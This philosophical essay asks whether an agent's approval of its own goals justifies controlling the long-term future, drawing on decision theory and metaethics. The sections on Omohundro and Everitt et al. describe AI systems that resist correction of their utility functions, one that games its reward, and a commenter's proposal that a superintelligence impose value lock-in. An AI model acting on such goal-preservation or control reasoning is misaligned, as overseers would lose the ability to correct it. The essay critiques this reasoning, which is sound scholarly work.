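# Whether approving of one's own goals can justify controlling the long-term future

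## What does the argument from good goals to control of the future say?

Philosophers and others who write about the long-term future ask which values will shape the next thousands or millions of years, and whether anyone alive now could settle this in advance. One argument starts from the premise that an agent that judges outcomes by its own goals will tend to find those goals the best available, since they supply the standard. It can then seem to follow that the agent ought to make sure that these goals, and no others, guide everything that comes later. This draws a very broad conclusion from a nearly trivial premise. Few people defend the whole argument outright, though several writers come near it. Its parts draw on decision theory (the study of how an agent with given aims should choose), moral philosophy and political philosophy.

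### The terms

Suppose a retired violinist sells her house and uses the money to found a music school. She writes a charter that requires the school to teach children classical violin for free, forever, and bars future trustees from amending these terms.

Her wish that children should play the violin is a terminal goal, something she values for its own sake. Good heating in the practice rooms is an instrumental goal. She wants it because children play badly with cold fingers, and she would drop it without regret if someone showed her that they don't. Her value system is the full set of standards by which she ranks outcomes and actions, including any she has for changing those standards. For example, she might trust a change of mind that came from long talks with other teachers but distrust one that came from flattery.

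She ranks her charter above rival charters for a brass band and a football club because she judges all three by how well they serve the violin. This is an example of self-endorsement, in which a value system ranks at least as high as any rival "by its own lights". That phrase means only that the ranking uses the value system's own standards. A bandmaster with the same money would use his own standards and reach a different verdict.

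Control of the future is the power to settle which values shape events over the very long run, even against opposition. The founder has a little of this power because she has an endowment, trustees who owe their posts to the charter, and a court that will enforce the charter against parents who would prefer guitar lessons. She fears value drift, a change in values over time that no one chose and that earlier holders would not approve of. For example, one generation of trustees might rent out the hall for weddings to pay for the roof, and the next might find that weddings pay for everything. After a century the school could be mainly a wedding venue, though no trustee ever voted to abandon the violin.

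In her last clause, she aims at lock-in, a state in which no one, or hardly anyone, can change the values that guide events. The entry *Value lock-in* on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site, gives only the strict version, in which change has become impossible. The philosopher William MacAskill, who made the idea central to his book *What We Owe the Future* (2022), finds that version awkward. In *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), an essay for the research organisation Forethought, he points out that rulers who keep shaping a society in the same way could change their minds at any time but won't, and he thinks such rulers are among the central cases the word should cover. The best definition he knows comes from Lukas Finnveden, C. Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman. Before global value lock-in, powerful actors might end up with any of many different values; afterwards, they all hold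 values from a much smaller set, and any of them is very unlikely to adopt values from outside it. On this definition, lock-in is a matter of degree. *On What we Owe the Future, Part 3* (2022), a blog post on the book, opens with MacAskill's own image for this, glass that is still hot but may later cool, set and become much harder to reshape.

A person can also adopt a goal that works like an unamendable clause. In MacAskill's example, someone chooses to want to obey a religious teacher and, in the same act, to want to keep wanting this. He also describes a charter on the largest scale, where a single dominant power gives an AI system the task of enforcing a constitution indefinitely. Whether that would work is a separate question from whether anyone would have good grounds for doing it.

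### The four steps

With G standing for an agent's goals, the argument runs as follows.

1. Judged by G, a future that G shapes beats every other future.
2. So G is perfect by its own lights, and no replacement for it would be an improvement.
3. So whoever holds G has reason to control the whole future and to keep G from changing.
4. So the holder is justified in doing this, and G deserves control.

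As worded, the argument doesn't require G to be kind or wise, so the founder can use it to favor the violin, the bandmaster can use it to favor brass, and a tyrant can use it to favor himself.

Each "so" relies on more than the argument states. Step 1 compares futures and step 2 compares sets of goals, so moving between them assumes that a set of goals is as good as the future it leads to. Step 3 infers a reason for action from a ranking. This is a natural inference, since someone who prefers one outcome has at least some reason to bring it about, but the strength of that reason depends on what else the agent cares about. If the founder also values the judgement of the trustees who will run the school after her, that counts against the last clause by her own standards. Step 4 then moves from her reason to a claim on everyone else.

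### Two senses of "perfect"

Step 2 depends on the word "perfect", which has two meanings here. The charter may be perfect in the sense that the founder ranks nothing above it, or in the sense that it contains no errors. On the day she signs, she can be sure of the first while knowing very little about the second. For example, she may never have heard a cello played well, or she may have written "children" without considering whether a boy of seventeen is one.

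It is harder to say what an error in a terminal goal would be, and philosophers disagree about it. Moral realists hold that there are moral truths independent of anyone's attitudes. If they are right, a set of goals can rank highest by its own standard and still be wrong. Anti-realists deny that there are such truths. Something like error is still possible on their view, because an agent's present goals can differ from its values on reflection, which are the values it would hold after learning more, thinking longer and removing inconsistencies.

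Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who explored these themes in the essay series *Otherness and control in the age of AGI*, described the anti-realist picture in a lecture at Stanford University in October 2024. A person who cares about people may come to ask whether it matters where or when those people live, and an agent that cares only about paperclips may come to ask which bent pieces of metal count as paperclips. Both can make progress on their questions, but on this picture they reach different conclusions because each inquiry remains tied to what the agent cared about at the start. So even an anti-realist can accept that an agent would give up its current top goals if it thought further.

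It is therefore easy to establish that goals are "top by my ranking", but an onlooker learns little from this. Knowing that the goals are "free of error" would be far more informative, and step 1 does not establish it. The second half of step 2 claims that no replacement would be an improvement, which is harmless if "improvement" means a higher place in the present ranking but bold if it means that there is nothing left to correct.

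### Three conclusions

The end of the argument conflates three claims the founder might make. The first is that she has a reason, by her own standards, to make the charter unamendable. The second is that she can justify doing so to others, by offering grounds that the trustees, the parents and the children of later centuries ought to accept even if they care less for the violin than she does. The third is that she, or her vision of the school, deserves on merit to have authority over it.

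Having a reason to do something is different from being able to justify it to others, and neither is the same as deserving a position or having a right to it. A burglar has a reason to wear gloves but can't justify wearing them to the householder. A passenger who grabs the wheel when the bus driver faints can justify it to everyone on board, but she hasn't earned a job with the bus company. A losing candidate may have been the better one, and may even have deserved the office, but still has no right to take it by force.

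Steps 1 to 3, if they succeed, provide a reason by the holder's own standards. Step 4 adds the other two, which the earlier steps do not address. Carlsmith shows how wide this gap is for an anti-realist who wants to shape the values of later generations. Such a person cannot say that the values have independent authority or come from God; they are, in his words, "just yours". He thinks trying to pass them on to everyone who comes later can begin to look tyrannical, especially if the method is something like brainwashing. An anti-realist might still justify the attempt to others by appealing to things those people also care about, but that would be a new argument and would have to start from other people's standards.

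### Who comes near the argument

The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky comes close to the first three steps in *Value is Fragile* (2009). He argues that the future will contain almost nothing of worth unless it is shaped by a goal system that has inherited human "morals and metamorals" in detail. Metamorals are, roughly, the standards by which people revise their morals. He thinks losing even one value could be enough, and imagines a mind that has nearly every human value except the dislike of repetition. It finds one excellent experience and replays it until the end of time. Such a mind cannot be counted on to correct itself, because replaying the experience is not a mistake by its own goals. Yudkowsky argues that change for the better requires a criterion of improvement, and that the criterion for distinguishing improvement from noise exists only in human brains. He concludes that people cannot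 "let go of the steering wheel" and still end up with anything of value.

That is a strong case for something like step 3, and it does not depend on conceit. Good things come about because someone who values them works for them, and if the last such agent loses all influence, no one is left to bring them back. But Yudkowsky counts the wish to change and move forward among the values worth keeping, and he says that a future gone right would be full of beings whose lives he could not understand. He does not ask anyone to freeze present morals. He wants to preserve the means of correcting our values along with the values themselves, which is hard to reconcile with a reading of step 2 on which nothing needs correcting. He also does not claim that anyone deserves to rule. He writes about human values in general, and Carlsmith has pressed the question of whether the reasoning can stop there or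 sets each person against every other.

Open support for lock-in is rare. One example comes from a commenter in an online discussion of what might happen to human values once people have built superintelligent AI. The commenter is no authority, but the reasoning is clear. What people call value drift covers two processes. Instrumental values change as people learn more about the world, and this is good. Terminal values change for complicated and sometimes random reasons, and this is almost certainly bad, because no fact can show a terminal value to be mistaken. (That is the gap between "is" and "ought": statements of fact do not by themselves yield a statement of what anyone should want.)

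The commenter argues that apparent moral learning can change instrumental values while leaving terminal values the same. For example, someone who wants all human beings to flourish but thinks some race subhuman might meet its members and begin to care about them. According to the commenter, this person's instrumental value has changed, but their terminal value has not. The commenter therefore wants terminal values locked in as soon as superintelligence arrives, and predicts that a system with the right values would reason the same way and start the lock-in itself, which would do people no disservice. The commenter allows a few exceptions, such as an agent accepting a change of goals in return for an enormous gain by the standards of its present ones. If moral realists are right that knowledge draws rational agents towards the good, the commenter thinks the dispute hardly matters, since everyone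 would reach the same values.

The weak point is the word "bad". A change in terminal values is bad when judged by the values held before the change, so the argument repeats step 2. Facts cannot refute a terminal value, but its holder might still reject it on reflection. The commenter also refers to "people" without saying whose terminal values the system would lock in. The writer who started the discussion raised the more practical objection that nobody has a list of people's terminal values. The human body treats thirst and hunger as ends, many people have never sorted their wants into ends and means, and some now pay for drugs that reduce their appetite. The commenter saw taking these drugs as an ordinary calculation about means and thought the sorting was straightforward in principle. That may be true, but it would have to be done before an immediate lock-in.

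Robin Hanson, an economist, suspects that many more people hold this attitude than openly defend it. In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In* (2022), he guesses, without citing a survey, that a great many people believe they already know the best values, fear that those values would lose in open competition, and so want rules that limit competition and change. He exempts MacAskill, who is less sure that the values now popular are the best ones. MacAskill thinks that if lock-in is coming anyway, people should push for open-minded and morally exploratory values. He adds that removing the risk of lock-in altogether would be better still, in a passage that appears in *On What We Owe the Future, part 6* (2023), another blog post on his book.

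Carlsmith's lecture is unusual because he describes the pull towards control as a danger in reasoning he partly shares. The reasoning starts from mistrust of both nature and intelligence. Nature is indifferent, so events will not turn out well if left to themselves, and intelligence does not lead agents to the same values, so one cannot simply trust whoever is cleverest. That leaves agents who share one's own values to steer events, and the agent whose values are most like one's own is oneself. Carlsmith calls some of the intuitions behind this hazy and says they fall well short of an airtight argument. But he finds parts of the premises plausible, and he refuses to reject them merely because someone could use them to justify frightening conduct. He objects to where they seem to lead. In an earlier essay from the same series, he grants that goodness needs enough power to protect itself but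 denies that it therefore needs to be dictator.

Step 1 depends on whether a fixed goal rates higher than every rival by its own standard, and under what conditions. Step 2 depends on whether a value system's approval of itself is any evidence that it is good, and whether an agent that judges its goals perfect thereby rules out improving them. Step 3 affects those who hold other goals, so it matters whose values the argument excludes. The best support for this step is the fear that declining control would leave the future to something worse, but the step is much weaker if people can steer the future without fixing today's goals. Step 4 depends on whether having good values would give someone the right to decide for others.

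## Why does a fixed goal rank itself above every rival?

Steps 1 to 3 rest on a comparison that an agent makes when it considers changing its goals. Decision theorists describe an agent's goals with a utility function, a rule that gives every outcome a number and gives higher numbers to the outcomes the agent prefers. Call the agent's present utility function U0 and a rival U1. The agent predicts what will happen if it keeps U0 and what will happen if it adopts U1, and then scores both predictions. It hasn't switched yet, so it scores them with U0. It has a reason to switch only if

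E[U0 | switch to U1] > E[U0 | keep U0]

Here E stands for the expected score, the average over the possible outcomes, weighted by how likely the agent thinks each one is. The left side is usually smaller because, after a switch, the agent would work to raise U1, which rarely raises U0 as much as working on U0 directly would.

Suppose a planner cares only about how many public gardens there will be, and someone offers her a pill that would make her care only about libraries. She expects to build 100 gardens and 5 libraries if she refuses the pill, and 5 gardens and 100 libraries if she takes it.

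| | She keeps gardens as her goal | She switches to libraries |
|---|---|---|
| Score by the gardens goal | 100 | 5 |
| Score by the libraries goal | 5 | 100 |

She uses the top row, so she refuses the pill. If she had started with caring about libraries and someone had offered her a gardens pill, she would have used the bottom row and refused by the same margin. The table would look the same if one goal were admirable and the other foolish, which raises the separate question of whether self-endorsement is any evidence of a goal's quality.

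The result also depends on facts about the world. If the planner has retired and her goals no longer affect what gets built, the two columns are identical and she has no reason to refuse the pill. If every new library came with two courtyard gardens, switching would produce 205 gardens, compared with 110 if she kept her goal, so she ought to take the pill. Step 1 therefore holds when the agent's future conduct matters and pursuing the rival goal would produce less of what the agent now wants, but it isn't a truth of logic.

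The same comparison applies to other people. A stranger who builds a library on land the planner could have planted prevents as many gardens as the planner's later self would by building it. Her reason for refusing the pill is therefore also a reason to want other builders to share her goal, or to keep them away from the land. This is the inference in step 3 from keeping a goal to controlling events. The strength of the reason depends on how many gardens she would have to give up to gain control, and on whether she cares about gardens in the distant future at all.

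### Omohundro's argument and its formal version

*The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro, 2008) used this reasoning to predict how advanced AI systems would behave. By a "drive" Omohundro meant a tendency that will be present unless someone explicitly counteracts it. He argued that systems able to improve themselves would clarify their goals and represent them as utility functions, and that almost all of them would then protect those functions from modification. A goal is more likely to be achieved if later versions of the system also work towards it. Protecting a goal doesn't require a separate wish to stay the same, since the planner can refuse the pill purely for the sake of the gardens.

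A system has to clarify its goals first because it may have several that conflict. In *AGI 08 Talk The Basic AI Drives* (2009), a version of his talk on the Self-Aware Systems website, Omohundro imagines a chess-playing system that should also play checkers. It has to decide how much each game matters before it can choose a move, and a utility function gives it those weights.

Writers on AI now treat goal preservation as a standard example of a convergent instrumental goal, one that is useful for a very wide range of other goals. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) lists it, along with self-preservation, among the commonly suggested candidates.

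Hibbard (2011) gave an early formal result in *Model-based Utility Functions*. He proved that an agent will not change its utility function if it modifies itself only when it expects a strict increase in value. He required a strict increase because there is no point in making the effort for no gain. Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016) then asked, in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, which features of an agent this result depends on. In their model, the agent chooses both an ordinary action and its next utility function at each time step. They assume it can make any modification at any time, and they distinguish three kinds of agent by how each values the future.

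A hedonistic agent scores each future moment with whatever utility function it will have at that moment. An ignorant agent uses its current utility function but predicts the future as if a modification would leave its conduct unchanged. A realistic agent also uses its current utility function, and it correctly predicts that a changed version of itself would act differently. Applied to the planner, the three methods give these scores:

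| Kind of agent | Score if she keeps gardens | Score if she switches to libraries | Attitude to the pill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | 100 | 100 | Open to it, and keener on an easier goal |
| Ignorant | 100 | 100 | Indifferent |
| Realistic | 100 | 5 | Refuses |

For a hedonistic agent, the best choice is a utility function that gives every outcome the maximum score. Everitt and colleagues illustrate this with a program designed to win at chess. The program sends its moves through a text interface which, because of a bug, also accepts a command that resets the program's utility function to the maximum score. A hedonistic program sends the command and then no longer has any incentive to win. An ignorant agent has no incentive to send it, but may damage itself by accident because it can't predict how a modification would change its later behavior.

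The realistic program leaves its utility function alone because it predicts that it would win fewer games if that function always gave the maximum score. The central theorem of Everitt and colleagues generalises this to any agent that starts out choosing optimally by the realistic method. Every later version of the agent will also act optimally by the original utility function, though it may still make harmless changes to itself, such as ones that speed up its calculations. Hibbard's earlier result was weaker. It showed only that some optimal policy makes no modifications, which left open whether other optimal policies might make harmful ones.

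So an agent preserves its goals only if it foresees the effects of modifying itself and judges those effects by its current utility function. A good model of the world provides only the foresight, and Everitt and colleagues note that an agent with such a model could still value the future in the ignorant way. They call it "nearly tautological" that a realistic agent does well by its initial utility function, because it maximises that function. If its designers specified the function wrongly and later try to correct it, the agent will resist them. The theorem therefore supports the harmless reading of step 2, that nothing ranks higher by G, and it would hold just as well for a utility function full of errors.

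### Agents that maximise imperfectly

The theorem assumes an agent that always takes the best available action. *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify* (Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak, 2020) drops that assumption and examines four kinds of imperfection. An agent may choose slightly suboptimal actions, have a slightly wrong utility function, have slightly wrong beliefs about its environment, or discount the future too steeply. In the last three cases, the ability to self-modify does not increase the worst possible loss, and the loss does not grow over time. An agent with a slightly wrong utility function keeps it, so the error stays about the same size indefinitely.

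Suboptimal choice is different because of the way discounting works. These agents multiply the value of each later time step by a factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, so a loss of size δ at step t counts as only γ^(t−1) × δ when viewed from the start. Suppose the agent's choices may fall short of the best by at most ε, also measured from the start. Then the loss at step t can be as large as

ε / γ^(t−1)

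up to the most the agent could ever lose, which is 1/(1−γ). The permitted loss grows exponentially with time. With γ = 0.9 the most the agent can lose is 10 units. If ε is 0.1, or one per cent of that, the formula allows a loss of about 1 unit at step 23 and of everything by step 45. An agent that looks 99 per cent rational today may therefore adopt a modification that ruins it later, because by its present reckoning the ruin is too distant to matter much.

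This is a worst case. Tětek and colleagues don't claim that every such agent will deteriorate this badly, and they leave out any outside correction. But the result matters for an argument about the very long run, because an agent that discounts the future has only a weak reason, by its own standards, to protect its goals over distant centuries, and small errors of choice can outweigh that reason. Heavier discounting makes the deterioration faster. Step 3 therefore covers the whole future only if the holder of G cares about distant times nearly as much as about the present and also chooses almost without error.

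### Goals that an agent would give up

*An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström, 2020) lists three exceptions from Omohundro's own paper, in which an agent would want to change its utility function. The agent may have a preference about the form of the function itself, storing the function may take a lot of resources, or changing it may improve the agent's dealings with other agents.

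Goals that refer to themselves belong to the first situation. If the planner's strongest wish were to stop caring about gardens, the switch itself would score highly under U0, and she would take the pill. Some apparent changes of goal leave the goal intact. Miller and colleagues describe an agent that wants one thing if a mathematical conjecture is false and another if it is true. When the agent learns the answer, its behavior will change, but it can keep the same utility function, which already covered both cases.

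Bargains are a more important exception. Suppose the planner needs land that belongs to a man who cares only about libraries. She promises to build him some libraries if he lets her use it, but he refuses because he can see that she will have no reason to keep her word once she has the land. They fight over it, and she expects to end up with 20 gardens. Now suppose she can take a different pill in front of him, one that makes her care equally about gardens and libraries. He then trusts her, they work together, and she expects 50 gardens and 50 libraries. By U0, switching scores 50 and keeping the goal scores 20, so she should dilute her gardens goal even when she judges by that goal alone.

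Miller and colleagues tell a story about a machine whose only goal is to make paperclips. Its programmers might turn it off, and it can't credibly promise to look after them, so it rewrites its utility function to give their wishes the same weight as paperclips. It later adds the flourishing of humanity to reassure everyone else, and makes its code easier to read so that people can check the change. When it eventually becomes powerful enough to break its promises, it no longer has a reason to. It now ranks its new goals first, just as it once ranked the old one, so it even searches its own code for any hidden mechanism that would turn it back into a pure paperclip maximiser.

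An agent benefits from changing its goals to win better treatment only if others can at least partly observe the change and the agent cares how they treat it. An agent far more powerful than everyone around it doesn't need to bargain, and Miller and colleagues expect it to keep its original goal. An agent with a few strong rivals would make some concessions. Under fierce competition, where falling slightly behind means destruction, they think agents would give up nearly all of their original goals and end up with almost identical utility functions. An agent that already controls the future therefore has the strongest reason to keep its goals fixed, while one still struggling for control may have to give up some of its goals to gain it.

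### The timing problem

In all these exceptions the agent still applies the original test. Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, question whether rationality requires the agent to pass it. They separate means-rationality, which is taking suitable means to one's ends, from ends-rationality, which is choosing one's ends for good reasons. Omohundro's argument appeals only to means-rationality. They argue that abandoning a goal never violates means-rationality, because the agent hasn't failed to take any required means before it abandons the goal, and afterwards it no longer has that goal.

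In an example from the online discussion of *A timing problem for instrumental convergence*, Ronya has the goal of eating cake whenever someone offers it. On Monday night she decides to drop this goal. On Tuesday a friend offers her cake and she declines. She didn't fail at her goal on either day, because there was no cake on Monday and she no longer had the goal on Tuesday.

Way's *Defending the Wide-Scope Approach to Instrumental Reason* describes a view on which instrumental rationality requires you either to intend the necessary means to your end or not to intend the end. Someone who intends to catch the early train and believes she needs an alarm, but refuses to set one, is incoherent. She can fix this by setting the alarm or giving up on the train. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Instrumental Rationality*, critics object that this view treats all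 the ways out as equal. She could also become coherent by ceasing to believe that she needs the alarm, which seems less rational than either of the others. But if dropping the end is a legitimate way to comply, it isn't obvious why an agent that drops its terminal goal has done anything irrational.

The obvious reply is that the irrationality comes earlier, when the decision is made. One critic gives the example of Marian, who wants to paint a wall blue and needs two days to do it. Unless she presses a button on the first day, she will lose this goal overnight and never finish. She knows this and doesn't press it. While she is deciding, she still wants the wall to be blue and knows she must keep the goal to finish painting it. So she fails to take a necessary means to a goal she has at the time.

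Southan and his co-authors anticipated this objection, which they call the delay objection. They answer that means-rationality does not forbid setting oneself up to fail at a goal one will no longer have when the failure occurs. The critic replies that neglecting a necessary means makes someone means-irrational, whether or not she ever fails at a goal while she still has it.

The critic has the stronger argument when the goal is a state of the world. Marian wants the wall to be blue, and it won't turn blue if she loses interest in it. Ronya's case seems more favourable to the paper because most people want cake only if they will still want it when it arrives. A person who loses her taste for cake has lost nothing she cared about on Monday. The founder of the violin school is in Marian's position because she wants children to play the violin long after her death, when she will have no wishes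 at all. The goals that matter in the argument for controlling the future are of the same type.

Another commenter, Seth Herd, argued that the paper describes a goal that isn't a desire. If someone tells his boss that his goal is to finish a report but he has no desire to finish it, Herd wouldn't call that much of a goal. He thinks a goal includes the mechanism that makes a system choose the actions it expects to achieve that goal, and that this mechanism would also stop the system from deciding to abandon the goal. Southan agreed that this was the place to look for a challenge to the argument and said he was writing another paper about it.

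He also granted that keeping a goal is usually rational, because it normally makes an agent more likely to achieve it. The paper denies only that abandoning the goal is irrational. This doesn't undermine step 3, under which the holder of G has a reason, but not necessarily a requirement, to keep G from changing.

### Agents without a fixed goal

The exchange also raised a more basic doubt about whether the agents in question have a fixed utility function. One commenter contrasted an agent that scores every future moment by the values it has now with an agent that scores each moment by the values it will have then. The first protects its values, while the second, like the hedonistic agent of Everitt and colleagues, would like to acquire values that are very easy to satisfy. The commenter knew of no satisfactory formal description of an agent that is indifferent to changes in its goals, but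 thought people were roughly of the first kind and that current AI systems seemed to be "a bit like that". Southan found this plausible but pointed out that it rests on evidence about particular kinds of agent, whereas Omohundro's argument was supposed to cover almost any intelligent system.

Another participant doubted that real AI systems would store a goal as a formula, and expected it to emerge from the workings of a complex system. Much the same is true of people. If the founder of the school cares about both the violin and the judgement of future trustees, she may never have decided how much of one she would give up for the other. She might rank the unamendable charter first on a day when she has just heard a fine pupil, but not on another day. In that case, there is no single U0 to use in the comparison.

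A defender of the argument can reply that any rational agent has a utility function. Miller and colleagues cite a standard economics theorem that such a function can represent the preferences of any rational agent, however many things the agent cares about. Omohundro thinks self-improving systems will work out the weights between their conflicting goals, which is a reason to expect them to move toward having a utility function.

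But the theorem applies only to preferences that are already consistent, and it doesn't limit what they are about. If the founder did settle her weights, the resulting function might give a high score to futures in which the trustees amend the charter after careful thought. An amendable charter could then score higher than an unamendable one. In that case, her values would still rank first by their own standard, but meeting that standard would mean leaving the charter open to change.

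## Is a value system's approval of itself evidence that it is good?

The founder of the violin school ranks nothing above her charter. Step 2 treats this fact about her ranking as a fact about the charter. Philosophers who study learning from evidence have examined the same inference in methods for forming beliefs, where the problem is easier to see because anyone can check such a method against the facts.

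### Methods that recommend themselves

David Lewis, in *Immodest Inductive Methods* (1971), asked how a person should choose an inductive method, meaning a systematic way of deciding how strongly to believe things based on evidence. Everyone wants the most accurate method, but nobody can identify it without already knowing the answers. The best anyone can do is pick the method with the highest estimated accuracy, but making that estimate requires an inductive method. Lewis compared this to consumer magazines that rank consumer magazines, since a reader has to choose one before she knows whose ranking to use.

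Lewis calls a method "immodest" if, by its own estimates, no rival is more accurate. He argued that nobody can go on trusting any other kind. Suppose a shopper completely trusts a magazine that rates a competitor as a best buy and itself as unacceptable. She should follow its advice and switch. If the competitor rates a third magazine above itself, she has to switch again, and she can stop only when she reaches a magazine that rates itself best.

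But a magazine doesn't earn a reader's trust by recommending itself. Lewis borrowed the example of a fortune-teller who looks into her crystal ball to find out whether it is reliable and sees the answer "Yes". "Immodesty is too easy to come by," he wrote. An adequate method has to be immodest, meaning that it recommends itself, but we must choose among immodest methods on other grounds.

He also found that self-approval can pick out a terrible method. Suppose someone draws marbles from a jar of red and blue ones. The philosopher Rudolf Carnap had studied a family of methods for estimating the probability that the next marble will be red. Each method adds λ imaginary marbles, half of them red, to the marbles already drawn, and uses the share of red in the total as the probability. If the first marble drawn is red, the probability that the next one will be red is 2/3 with λ = 2 and 11/21, or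 about 52 per cent, with λ = 20. With λ = 0, which adds no imaginary marbles, it is 100 per cent.

Lewis proved that exactly one method in this family is immodest on any given sample, if accuracy means a low average squared error of the kind Carnap used. When all the marbles drawn so far are the same color, the only method that approves of itself is λ = 0, which becomes certain after one marble.

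Lewis blamed the measure of accuracy and kept immodesty as a requirement. Stephen Spielman then proposed a measure that ignores how a method would do in circumstances the evidence has already ruled out. On that measure, as Lewis reported in *Spielman and Lewis on Inductive Immodesty* (1974), every method in the family is immodest on any evidence, so requiring self-approval doesn't narrow the choice. On the earlier measure, the same requirement selects an absurd method.

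Self-approval is weak evidence that a value system is good because bad systems approve of themselves almost as often as good ones do. An observation supports a hypothesis only to the extent that it is more likely if the hypothesis is true than if it is false. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that a tenth of all value systems are good, that all the good ones rank themselves first, and that 95 per cent of the bad ones do too. Learning that a particular system ranks itself first should then raise the probability that it is good from 10 per cent to about 10.5 per cent. Learning that it ranks a rival first would lower the probability to zero, since no good system does that in this example.

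### From beliefs to values

Part of Lewis's result applies directly to values. A person can hold a value system stably only if it doesn't lead her to adopt a rival.

Even so, failing the test is less damaging for values than for beliefs. An inductive method that recommends a rival is less accurate than that rival by its own estimate. The planner who dilutes her love of gardens to win her neighbor's trust does so because caring about libraries as well will get her more gardens, not because she has found anything wrong with gardens. A good value system could recommend its own replacement for a similar reason, so the invented figure of zero is too low.

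The larger difference is that Lewis's methods are all meant to be accurate. The magazines may disagree about which of them is best, but they agree that a good magazine tests toasters properly. The violinist and the bandmaster have no such common aim. They are like two magazines that ranked magazines by different standards, one by the accuracy of their tests and the other by the quality of their paper, so that each could put itself first without disputing any of the other's facts.

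Lewis also required anyone who calls a method immodest to specify the rivals it beats and the evidence available. The founder compared her charter with one for a brass band and one for a football club, but not with one for a school that teaches every instrument or the one she would have written after ten years in charge. In practice, "nothing ranks higher" often means "nothing I thought of ranks higher", which is a weaker claim than step 1.

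In her lectures *The Sources of Normativity*, Christine Korsgaard (1992) uses imagined visitors from Jupiter to explain the philosopher Bernard Williams's account of what an outside check on beliefs is. The visitors can't see colors, but they hear something when light reaches them. A human says the sky is blue, and a visitor says it hums. Both remarks have implications about wavelengths, and if those implications match, each side has some reason to think its senses are tracking something real. Creatures with different senses could in this way come to agree about the world because of how the world actually is.

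Williams doubted that ethics works like this. Korsgaard's example is a knight who says he will be dishonored unless he duels a man who has insulted him. He may be right about his standing among other knights, and it would be odd to treat his remark as a poor attempt to measure something that modern people measure better. Williams suggested thinking of a society's values as a place where people live, and asking whether it is a good place for human beings. The sciences of human nature could help answer that, and the answer wouldn't have to come from the society's own code.

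This gives the founder a better test than her own ranking. She could find out whether children at schools like hers flourish, and the bandmaster could accept the findings. But the findings will matter to him only if he cares whether children flourish, and an agent that isn't human may have no use for a theory of human flourishing.

### What is left of "deserves"

Step 4 is the claim that G deserves control, and what that could mean depends on whether there are moral truths. Korsgaard describes realism as the view that moral claims have authority over people because they are true. On that view, "G deserves control" could be correct whatever the bandmaster thinks of it.

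Self-approval would be evidence that a value system is good if value systems approved of themselves more often, or more firmly, when they were right. It is hard to see why they would. Chappell's *Knowing What Matters* sets out a related problem that the philosopher Sharon Street raises for moral realists. If moral truths don't cause people's moral intuitions, then natural causes do, and people can coherently hold very different moral views. It would be a "striking coincidence", in Street's phrase, if those causes had led anyone to the one true morality. Her argument threatens to leave realists with moral truths that nobody has any reason to think they know.

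A realist can answer that some starting points are better than others, and that people who begin from a good one can learn moral truths from it. Similarly, someone with normal color vision can tell red from green, even though a color-blind person may feel just as confident. This seems a fair reply to the charge that nobody could know anything about morality. But the person with normal vision knows the colors because her eyes work, not because she trusts them. An onlooker who doesn't know whose eyes work can't find out by asking each person how much they trust their own. So a realist can say that G deserves control, but needs something other than G's approval of itself to show it. Whether true values entitle anyone to rule would still be a separate question, although C. S. Lewis thought that only objective value could keep rule from being tyranny.

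Anti-realists have to explain "deserves" in some other way. The Oxford philosopher R. M. Hare thought that when people say something matters, they are expressing concern for it. Parfit objects in *Normativity* that on this view we aren't claiming that these things really do matter. Hare saw no loss in that, because he couldn't make sense of any stronger claim people might have meant. If he is right, the founder who says her charter deserves to last forever is expressing how much she wants it to, and the bandmaster can express the same wish about his own charter just as sincerely. That may be enough for each of them to live by their values, but step 4 needs much more, because it is meant for people who don't share the wish.

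An anti-realist can still give the word "deserve" more content than this. A runner who finishes first deserves the medal under the rules of the race, and we can say so without settling the nature of moral truth. The founder might likewise deserve authority over the school under rules that the parents and trustees also accept, but then her high opinion of the violin would be irrelevant to her claim.

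She might also appeal to her values on reflection. Greif (2025), in *A Critique of Metaethical Constructivism*, describes Street's own theory as a form of anti-realism that assumes no particular values but still allows an agent to be mistaken about what is "normatively true for them". Greif disputes the advantages that the theory's supporters claim for it. If the theory works, the founder could be wrong to think that her values support an unamendable charter, so her self-endorsement has a standard it can fail to meet. But even if she is right, her conclusion is true for her, and different normative claims are true for the bandmaster.

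### Harder tests

A defender of step 2 may grant all this about bare self-approval but say that G has passed a more serious test. David Hume proposed one in the eighteenth century. He thought that moral judgements come from a sentiment produced by sympathy, the tendency to share what other people feel. In *Conclusion of this book*, the last section of his *Treatise of Human Nature*, he argued that the moral sense gains force when people use it to judge its own source, because they approve of sympathy. He thought that people who explain morality as a basic instinct can also defend virtue, but can't point to an admirable source for the moral sense.

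Korsgaard finds in this passage a general test for any faculty that guides what people think or do, such as the understanding or the moral sense. Under this test, a faculty's verdicts have authority if it gives a positive verdict on itself when applied to its own workings.

Self-approval is a harder test to pass than it sounds. Hume believed that the understanding fails it, because a person who asks how likely her reasoning is to be correct, and then how reliable that estimate is, becomes less convinced at every stage. A moral code can fail too. Korsgaard mentions Bernard Mandeville's ironic claim that politicians invented virtue to keep people under control. She thinks that people who came to believe this would stop feeling bound by virtue, because the explanation gives them no reason to make sacrifices for it.

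The founder could test her own goal in the same way. She might trace her love of the violin to evenings when her father played for the neighbors, and be glad she got it from him. Or she might discover that she took it up because her mother looked down on brass bands, and that most of what she feels about the violin has to do with the neighbors. Her attachment might not survive that discovery. If it does survive a test that could have destroyed it, that is some evidence that the charter expresses what she cares about on reflection.

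But a narrower value system passes this test more easily, because it has fewer values that could count against its origins. Suppose a factory owner built a paperclip maximiser because he was greedy and careless. The machine judges its origins by how many paperclips they led to, so it rates his greed and carelessness very highly. The founder can be ashamed of where her goal came from because she also cares about honesty and kindness, but the machine has no other standard by which to fault its origins.

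Hume's contemporary Francis Hutcheson had already faced this problem. According to Korsgaard, Hutcheson imagined a critic who points out that people approve of a moral sense that favors benevolence and would condemn one that favored malice. That verdict is trivial if people use the benevolent moral sense itself to reach it. Hutcheson replied that people can also assess the moral sense from the standpoint of their own interests or of goodwill towards others. But they can't ask whether something is good without taking some standpoint.

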